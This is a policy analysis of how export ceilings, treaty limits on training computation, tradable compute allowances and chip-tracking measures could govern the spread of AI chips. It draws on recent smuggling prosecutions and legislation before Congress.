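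Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the chips that run the model. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of fast memory, so a single server could just hold the model. A limit on chips can therefore restrict how many copies of an open-weight model run in a country at once, but it would have to be close to zero to keep the model from running there at all.

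## Proposed treaties and tradable allowances for computation

Most of the treaties that researchers have proposed for limiting AI rely on counting computing operations, which officials can add up, unlike capability scores. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building AI far smarter than people.

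The drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so the draft limits the number of operations used in training, a measure that BIS's control on weights also used. Waiting for test results would be risky, because once a dangerous model existed, governments would also have to control who ran it.

### Limits on single training runs

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ must give the coalition's technical body access to its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² need no permission.

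To make these limits enforceable, the draft requires countries to declare and register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to open it to monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster just under the registration threshold could therefore do a small run in secret, but a run large enough to be banned would take too long to be practical.

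The ban would apply to models of a size that developers already train, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START treaty as a precedent for a limit below the current maximum. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each and required each to phase out more than 4,000. START shows that governments can accept such a limit, but it capped each country's total. Scher and colleagues also cite a closer match, the 1974 treaty that banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. It limited the size of each test but not the number of tests.

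Other proposals set the level higher. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the figures, including those of Andrea Miotti and colleagues and of Anthony Aguirre, who both add limits on processing speed:

| Proposal | Run banned above | Licence or monitoring from | Speed banned above | Licence or monitoring from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
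| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives the table's figure of 10²⁵ only as an example of an initial ceiling, and would have a panel of experts revise the ceiling regularly. The panel could lower it whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less computation.

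The speed limits can matter more than the limits on total operations. Miotti's 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is roughly the peak 8-bit speed of 5,000 H100s. A cluster running constantly at that speed would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so in practice the speed limit would keep most training runs well below the limit on total operations. At Aguirre's speed limit, which is ten times higher, the same run would take about four months.

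### When the sum of many runs matters

None of these thresholds limits the total computation across runs, so a hundred permitted runs of 10²⁴ operations can add up to 10²⁶. In January 2026 the world had the equivalent of 15 million H100s, which at half of peak speed could perform about 470,000 runs of 10²⁴ operations in a year.

Total computation matters little if the danger comes from a single, very capable model. A hundred models trained separately with 10²⁴ operations each do not combine into a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations.

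*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that a developer could split a large training run into pieces that each stay under a limit. An inspector would then have to add up all the computation behind the final model, including pieces done elsewhere or in earlier years.

Small runs can also lead to better methods. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so one run of 10²⁴ operations uses as much computation as 25,000 research projects of that size. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

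An export ceiling is usually meant to limit the total computing power a country can import. A government worried about a rival's cyberattacks or military planning cares how many copies of a model the rival can run, and a limit on the size of training runs does not affect that number. A country could keep every training run below 10²⁴ operations and still import ten million chips.

Scher and colleagues do provide for one yearly limit, on the number of AI chips produced worldwide. The coalition's executive council, initially the United States and China, could set it to leave room for replacing old chips and expanding modestly, but prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. The draft sets no figure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also recommends production quotas.

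### Capping a total and trading the shares

Several proposals from 2026 borrow from carbon markets, in which a government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents this scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, countries cap their production of computing power and robots, auction permits and let companies trade them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares the scheme to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income, because the state would share the revenue among its citizens. It also points out that companies would find this tax harder to evade, since they would have to buy permits before building anything.

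*plan a by ai 2040*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, quotes a limit of fourfold growth in computing power a year and an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. The computing power of chips sold worldwide has recently grown about 2.5 times a year, so the growth limit would have no effect at today's pace. It would matter only if AI and robots made factories expand much faster, as the scenario assumes. The commentary predicts that the limit will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious level for countries to agree on.

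*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a cap on the computation available for "high-stakes" training runs in each period. The number of permits a developer needs would be its computation times a multiplier based on an independent assessment of its safeguards. Suppose the multiplier is 0.5 for a careful developer and 2 for a careless one. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the first would need permits for 5 × 10²⁵ and the second for 2 × 10²⁶. This would give developers a financial reason to improve their safeguards, but the regulator would not control the total exactly. With permits for 10²⁷ operations, the industry could perform anywhere from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷.

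Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split up their work to stay out of the high-stakes category. Both problems are more serious than the article's optimism suggests. The harm from 10²⁶ operations depends almost entirely on what they produce, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

### How cap-and-trade would change a company's choice

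*Position*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, works out a scheme in mathematical detail. The scheme is meant to save energy, reduce emissions and help academics and small companies compete. National security appears in the paper only as a possible objection.

The scheme would cap the power that companies use to run finished models for customers. It leaves out training, because the paper considers a cap on all computation unrealistic and harmful to research. Each year a governing body would give free allowances to every company above a certain size:

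A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, measured in operations and based on its recent past. B is a benchmark for how much power an operation should need, and C is an adjustment that the governing body sets for each company. A company that actually needs E units of power per operation can then perform F operations:

F = A ÷ E = O × C × (B ÷ E)

If C is 1, a company as efficient as the benchmark can repeat its past output. One that needs half as much power per operation can double its output or sell the surplus allowances. Companies that run short can buy more, and unused allowances carry over to later years. The paper proposes giving allowances out for free to reduce the risk that companies move abroad.

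To show that trading reduces computation, the paper models a company choosing x, the number of operations it performs in a year. More operations improve its models, but by less and less. The remaining shortfall in performance is x^(−k), where k is a positive number, and each operation costs a. Without the scheme, the company maximizes

u(x) = −x^(−k) − ax

and the first theorem gives its best choice:

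x* = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k + 1))

In words, the company keeps adding operations until the next one costs as much as the improvement is worth.

With the scheme, the company has allowances for F operations and can sell y of them at a price b. A negative y means that it buys. It now maximizes −x^(−k) − ax + by, and x + y cannot exceed F. The second theorem gives:

x* = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1)) and y* = F − x*

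Each operation now costs the company *a* to perform and uses up an allowance worth *b*. The cost per operation rises from *a* to *a* + *b*, so the company performs fewer operations.

Take two invented companies, Alder and Birch, with k = 1. An operation costs Alder 0.01 and Birch 0.04, and allowances trade at 0.03:

| | Alder | Birch | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations without the scheme | 10 | 5 | 15 |
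| Operations their allowances cover | 7 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Operations with the scheme | 5 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Allowances traded | Sells 2 | Buys 2 | |
| Value of u without the scheme | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Value of u with the scheme | −0.19 | −0.48 | −0.67 |

Computation falls by 41%. Alder ends up slightly better off because it earns more from selling allowances than it loses by computing less. The paper likewise finds that a company benefits if its allocation is large enough. Birch loses more than Alder gains, although the model excludes any public benefit from lower emissions.

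### What the theorems assume

The formula for x* does not include F, the size of the allocation. If Alder received 1.8 and Birch 7, they would still perform 5 and 3.8 operations, and Alder would buy from Birch. The second theorem therefore proves that a price on operations reduces them, as a tax of 0.03 would, but not that the cap produces such a price.

In a real market the price would depend on the number of allowances. If the governing body issued 20 in this example, the companies would want only 15, so the price would drop to zero and computation would not fall. Christoph recounts a similar problem in the European Union's carbon market, where governments first issued too many permits and prices crashed. After regulators tightened the cap, the emissions it covered fell to about 47% below their starting level.

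The model also assumes that no company is large enough to influence the price, which is doubtful in an industry where five American companies hold most of the computing power. It covers a single year, so it does not account for allowances that companies save for later. It also leaves out revenue, although companies run AI models mainly because customers pay them to. A company with twice as many customers needs about twice as many operations, even if its AI models do not improve.

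The allowances are in units of power, but the theorems treat them as operations. If Alder sold an allowance to a company that needed twice as much power per operation, the buyer could perform only half as many operations with it. For the same reason, the cap would loosen as chips improved. According to the paper, the benchmark should tighten over time and reduce total computation, but if every company became more efficient at the same rate as the benchmark, B ÷ E would stay the same. The companies would use less power and perform as many operations as before.

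The paper raises two objections to its own proposal. The first is that regulation slows growth, and the paper cites an estimate that regulatory restrictions slowed US growth by about 0.8% a year from 1980 to 2012. The second is that a country may need unrestricted computing to stay ahead of its rivals, especially if human-level AI turns out to depend on scale. The paper replies only that a realistic scheme must balance these interests, which leaves the second objection largely unanswered. If one country adopted the cap alone, its companies would serve fewer customers while foreign competitors expanded.

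### Who would receive export allowances

If a government used the same formula for exports, O would be a company's past exports, and the benchmark would reward chips that need little power per operation. Those are generally the newest and most capable chips, which a government worried about security would most want to restrict. Such a government would have to drop the benchmark and allocate plain quantities of TPP.

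The reason for free allocation is also weaker for exports, because an American chip company could not easily escape the ceiling by moving production abroad. American export rules already cover many foreign-made chips. The government could therefore auction the allowances and keep the revenue, though the richest bidder could buy most of them.

Trading creates a further problem when the destination matters. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, notes that tradable permits are common in environmental law and rare elsewhere, and that they have sometimes led to "hot spots", where pollution builds up because local polluters bought the permits. Tradable export allowances could have the same effect. If buyers in one country offered the highest prices, exporters would use most of the world's allowances there while staying within the total limit.

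A government could prevent this with a separate ceiling for each destination, or with weights like Christoph's. Suppose chips for a high-risk country used three times as many allowances as the same chips for an ally. A ceiling of 3 billion would permit 3 billion TPP to allies or 1 billion to the high-risk country. But someone would have to choose the weights, and each foreign government would want a lower weight for its own country.

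### Whether unused allowances carry over

Carrying over unused permits makes sense for carbon dioxide, because the gas stays in the air so long that total emissions over many years matter more than when they occur. Timing matters more for chips. Suppose exporters may send a country 1 million H100-equivalents a year but send none for two years. If allowances carry over, 3 million could arrive in the third year, enough for several of the largest data centres at once. Scher and colleagues want their production limit to prevent this kind of sudden build-up.

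If allowances expired each December, no such burst could happen, but companies would have a reason to ship everything they could before then. A government could compromise by letting them keep, say, a tenth of their unused allowances. Saved allowances would also quickly matter less, because the world's stock of chips is growing so fast.

### Countries outside the agreement

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse sales to everyone else. Sales of the machines that make chips, even between members, would need the consent of the whole executive council, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave. Non-members could still rent chips located in member countries, under monitoring, unless the coalition decided to ban that too.

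*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar rule, the Secure Chips Agreement. It is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. A new international AI agency would set safety and security standards for advanced AI, and only countries that met them could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. A country that lost access would regain it once it complied.

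Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies record every transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips in its possession, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as a way to verify their location.
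4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not meet the agency's standards.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this plan and several like it depend on technical tools that are not yet reliable enough for governments to use.

The main incentive to join is a continued supply of chips. Chips soon become outdated, so even a country that stockpiled them would have to stay in the agreement to keep up. Members would also have a reason to enforce the rule, since a country with lax standards could attract AI developers as tax havens attract money.

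Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and foreign chip industries, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent having to qualify. It could also antagonize China, which Belfield does not expect to join at first. Belfield replies that existing American controls already cause these problems, and that the agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way in. This was a better answer in 2024, when the controls seemed likely to last. Since then BIS has approved sales of almost 880,000 advanced chips to China without any such agreement, so a government might reasonably expect to get chips by bargaining with Washington instead. The nuclear precedent is also mixed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons.

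The Secure Chips Agreement sets no limit on how much a qualifying country may import. Combined with an annual ceiling, it would allow free trade among members and cap their total exports to non-members. Members would then have to divide that total among their own companies. American and Soviet officials discussing arms sales in 1978 never reached the question of how to divide a total, because they could not agree on which regions to discuss. Members could avoid the problem by banning exports to non-members, but those countries would then have a strong reason to buy from China.

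### The argument that time is running out

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments are losing the ability to impose limits like these, whether or not they want them now. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, describes 15 developments that could make restraint harder and classifies each by how easily governments could reverse it. For example, they could reverse a refusal to accept inspections. Recovering chips that had spread to thousands of small owners would be difficult, and undoing the release of a dangerous model or a discovery that makes training cheaper would be almost impossible.

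The most direct threat to fixed thresholds is the fall in the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a threefold to a 60-fold reduction each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years at the slowest rate and in just over one year at the fastest. Anyone with an undeclared cluster could then train a model that the treaty was meant to ban.

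Developers are also learning to train one model across many separate sites, which makes small clusters more useful. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. If a developer trained a dangerous model, other governments could not be sure that the developer had deleted every copy.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and therefore recommends acting early. The same uncertainty makes the argument hard to test, since a government could hear it every year and never learn whether that point had passed. But the individual trends are well documented, and most of the recommended measures, such as locating existing chips and funding research on monitoring, would be useful even if the point of no return were decades away.

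The argument applies less strongly to a ceiling on exports than to a ban on training. A single hidden cluster can make a ban fail, but an export ceiling that misses 5% of shipments still limits most of the trade. The ceiling also applies to new chips, which Barnett considers much easier to track than those already sold because so few factories make them.

Barnett recommends that governments discourage direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large data centres, which are easier to find and monitor. If exporters followed this advice, fewer chips would go to small foreign buyers, and a ceiling that counted only shipments would miss more of the computing power that foreigners use.

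## Tracking chips and enforcing a ceiling

A ceiling on exports to one country is only as accurate as the exporters' information about where their chips end up. In several recent cases, American officials have alleged that chips sold to buyers outside China ended up there. Defendants in two of these cases have pleaded guilty.

### Allegations and guilty pleas

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of them, a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, has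 pleaded not guilty and that a sales manager is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and denies knowing of the scheme.

A company in Southeast Asia spent the $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers were diverted in one period, April and May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Sun's plea supports the claim that a scheme existed but does not establish that all the servers went to China.

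In an earlier, smaller case, Alan Hao Hsu, from the Houston area, pleaded guilty to smuggling charges involving $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors called it the first conviction for diverting AI chips.

The US has investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, over suspected chip export violations, but no court has ruled on the matter. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites a Bloomberg figure that the company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025, its agents checked Megaspeed's premises and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department later took over the criminal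 investigation, but the two departments announced no charges in their joint statement of November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore's police have found no offence so far, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

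On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. The strongest public allegation comes from an unnamed Indonesian official in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official said that police had found racks but no chips at the company's Indonesian branch, and that investigators believe much of its hardware went to China.

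The Sophgo case concerns chips that no American company sold. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC, which American rules had long barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and the United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025. That April Reuters reported that an investigation could lead to a fine of $1 billion or more for TSMC.

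CSIS, citing government sources, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these parts. Each has roughly a third of an H100's TPP. If the estimate is right and most of the parts worked, Huawei obtained several times as much computing power from them as the $2.5 billion of servers contained.

### How much computing power $2.5 billion buys

At $28,000 per H100, Epoch AI's estimate of the 2024 price, the money in the Super Micro case would buy:

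$2,500,000,000 ÷ $28,000 ≈ 89,000 H100s

89,000 × 15,832 ≈ 1.4 billion TPP

That is 1.8 times the 790 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given one country for three years. The estimate may be too high because a server's price covers more than its chips. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the total falls to 62,500 H100s, still 1.25 times the allocation. The estimate could instead be too low because some of the servers held B200s, which provide more TPP per dollar. The $510 million alone would come to between a quarter and just over a third of the allocation.

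Such an error would not affect a worldwide ceiling, because the servers would count when they left for Southeast Asia, but a ceiling on exports to China would not count any that were later sent on to China. If that ceiling were 790 million TPP and exporters had used all of it legally, the true total could be almost three times the limit. With a ceiling of 13.4 billion TPP, the estimated H200 allowance, the error would be about 10%. That is still more than the 8% by which Carter tried to cut arms sales, so a government could announce a cut of that size while actual exports rose.

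Officials could account for diversion by setting the ceiling lower. To do so, they would need to estimate how much diversion occurs, and criminal cases include only what investigators have found.

### From the factory to the data centre

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods of control on a four-step scale, from deployable now to speculative. The table is based on those ratings and on what companies and BIS were doing in December 2026.

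| Step | In use | Prototype or close to ready | Only proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register of chips | Customs data and companies' sales records | A shared register of serial numbers | Identities based on physical differences between chips |
| Running total for each exporter | Monthly reports on some shipments to five countries | None | The total itself |
| Location checks | Nvidia's software on some chips | Timed signals from all exported chips | Tamper-resistant location hardware |
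| Cloud reports | Billing records and customer checks | Identity checks coordinated between providers | Meters inside the chip |
| Inspection | Visits by BIS officers | Better analysis of satellite images | An international inspectorate for chips |
| Penalties | Fines, prison and the Entity List | None | Chips that slow down without a valid licence |

A register would list every chip when it left the factory, with its serial number, its TPP and who had ordered it. Each later owner would record the transfer and the chip's location. The register has to start at the factory because one that began with Nvidia's sales would have missed the parts in the Sophgo case.

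It is practical to start tracking chips at the manufacturers because so few companies make advanced ones. TSMC manufactures almost all of them, and three firms make the fast memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, seven of which include a register of chip locations.

Outsiders can already trace most frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further work would reduce this remainder to around a million, or 5% of the total. But knowing who owns the chips does not show which buildings they are in, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them.

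Keeping a running total requires bookkeeping more than new technology. BIS would subtract each shipment's TPP from the exporter's allowance on the day it left. Counting licences instead would overstate exports, as the H200 approvals did. Counting shipments would also prevent officials from choosing which year's ceiling a sale counts against, as Carter's officials could with the Saudi F-15s.

Serial numbers would let BIS count a chip only once if it passed through several distributors. They would also let BIS correct the total later. Suppose an exporter may send 100 million TPP a year to high-risk countries and has sent 90 million by October. Investigators then discover that 2,000 H100s it sold in Thailand are in one of those countries. Counting their 32 million TPP toward the high-risk limit puts the exporter 22 million over, though it may have done nothing wrong.

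**Location checks.** The best-developed method uses the time a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 750 kilometres away. It cannot be in Beijing, because a signal would need about 30 milliseconds to travel there and back. A slow response proves much less, because ordinary network delays can also cause one. The method can confirm that a chip is near its declared site, but a failed check is only a reason to investigate.

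*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the software version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no basic research. H100s already have security features that could support it. The survey cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system runs on more than 100,000 chips. It estimates their location from communication delays and data that the servers send, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, to install the system. It covers about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, and the requirement does not extend to foreign universities or to companies that run chips for their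 own use. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips after delivery but has not said how it will penalise customers who do not comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

**Reports from cloud companies.** To enforce a ceiling that includes rented computing power, officials could start with cloud companies' billing and operating records, which show the type of chip, the power used and the hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached set fractions of a limit, without looking at the customer's code. The November 2026 rule requires sellers and data centres to check who their customers are, but nobody combines each customer's totals across providers.

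Software can also help show what a customer is doing. In one set of tests, a program that analyzed power, network and processor use identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Researchers have not systematically tested how well such programs work when customers try to disguise what they are doing.

A ceiling on operations performed would ideally use a meter inside each chip. H100s already count their own operations, but engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and the chip's low-level software can access them. One alternative would put thousands of tiny security circuits on the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design would send all the chip's traffic through a separate processor in a sealed case. That processor would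 be easier to protect but might slow the chip.

None of these designs is ready. The survey cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the meter. If work started now, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A ceiling on shipped capacity does not need meters, which is a strong practical reason to prefer that kind of ceiling.

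Inspecting data centres needs no new technology, but inspections can fail. According to the indictment in the Super Micro case, Sun lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that had already gone to China. A register and a location check would give an inspector evidence to compare with the owner's account.

Inspectors also need to know where the data centres are. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that large cooling equipment makes data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, reliably visible in satellite images. One image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Missing small sites matters less for an export ceiling, because the ceiling applies only to new chips.

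Conspiring to break American export law carries up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that fines across all export cases are 18 times as high as under Biden. Prison is a suitable penalty for people who deliberately break the law, but not for the exporter in the example above, whose customer moved the chips.

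BIS could instead deduct the excess from the exporter's next allowance. Deducting exactly 22 million TPP would let the exporter borrow from next year's allowance without penalty, so the deduction would have to be larger to deter anyone. Companies would have a reason to do the location checks if BIS applied the full penalty only to exporters that had skipped them.

Researchers have also proposed chips that need a renewable licence to keep working. In one version, a chip whose licence expired would slow to 1% of its normal speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that the technology needs more research and that the politics are speculative, since few countries would accept a foreign government's power to shut down their data centres.

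### BIS's capacity

At least 22 months passed between the start of the Megaspeed investigation and the company's listing, so an annual ceiling would have expired before BIS knew whether to correct the count. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Commerce Secretary that his department had delayed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The New York Times reported that Commerce's agents had spent months on the case before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the department handed it to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said officials had followed proper procedure, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

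BIS had about $191 million in fiscal year 2024 to license and police all the goods it controls, not only chips. That is less than 8% of what the buyer in the Super Micro case spent on servers. The administration asked Congress for $303 million for 2026. In 2025 CNAS reported that a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The agency has also been losing licensing staff.

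The number of inspections depends on the smallest site that BIS wants to visit. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Many are in the United States or hold few AI chips, so a larger BIS could plausibly visit the rest every year. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 if the threshold is 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. BIS would have to rely on automatic location checks for most of those sites and send officers only when a check failed.

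### Why models are harder to track

Chips are easier to track than model weights. A chip can be in only one place, so if somebody removes it, the owner's inventory is one short. Copying a file of weights leaves the original where it was, so counting the developer's files would not reveal the copy. Chips also need power and cooling wherever they run (10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts day and night), while weights can be stored on ordinary drives, which need neither.

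A customs officer can open a crate and compare the chips with the invoice, but an auditor of API use has only the developer's logs to examine. Those logs identify an account, which may belong to a reseller rather than the end user.

The advantage of tracking chips depends on only a few factories making them. If China or another country produced advanced chips in large numbers, an American register would cover a shrinking share of the world's supply. The ceiling could still accurately limit American exports, but those exports would matter less.

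### The chip bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would legally require location checks. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software that reports a chip's location or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for a visit they expect, and argues that inspections should come at random or at very short notice. The Super Micro indictment makes this a reasonable concern.

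Two other bills would restrict sales directly. Lau and colleagues write that the latest version of the AI Overwatch Act would permanently end Chinese purchases of top-end chips and Chinese use of them over the internet. The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

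Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to put all three bills into the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 5 December, though it has passed one every year for half a century. None of the three bills, as these sources describe them, sets a yearly total. Nvidia has said it would accept limits from Congress on which chips, and how many, may go to countries of concern, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). That could include an annual ceiling, but Nvidia did not propose one.

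### Cost, privacy and trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than either statement because it already runs on 100,000 chips. The estimate of less than $1 million for timing servers suggests that the equipment would be cheap. Most of the cost would probably come from paying staff to investigate failed checks and from requiring sellers to keep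 records for years.

Privacy is a more serious problem for cloud reports than for location checks. Records of how customers use computing power can reveal business plans, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that an oppressive government could misuse a register of who owns chips. Officials could reduce the risk by collecting only the information they need to enforce the ceiling. A timed signal only has to show that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of a declared site, and a cloud report doesn't have to describe the customer's work. Even so, the survey concludes that stronger verification always means some loss of privacy.

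Foreign customers may also fear that the American government could one day control a chip that reports to an American company. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, which Nvidia denied having built. Supporters of location checks can reply that a check does not require an off-switch, and that a law could forbid combining the two. Buyers would have to trust that law to last, and American chip rules have changed several times since January 2025. Some proposals address this fear more directly by requiring several governments to consent to any shutdown, but nobody has worked out a detailed design. Most buyers have few alternatives for now, because Chinese factories cannot yet meet demand at home. Tracking would therefore be easier to introduce now than after foreign customers have another supplier.
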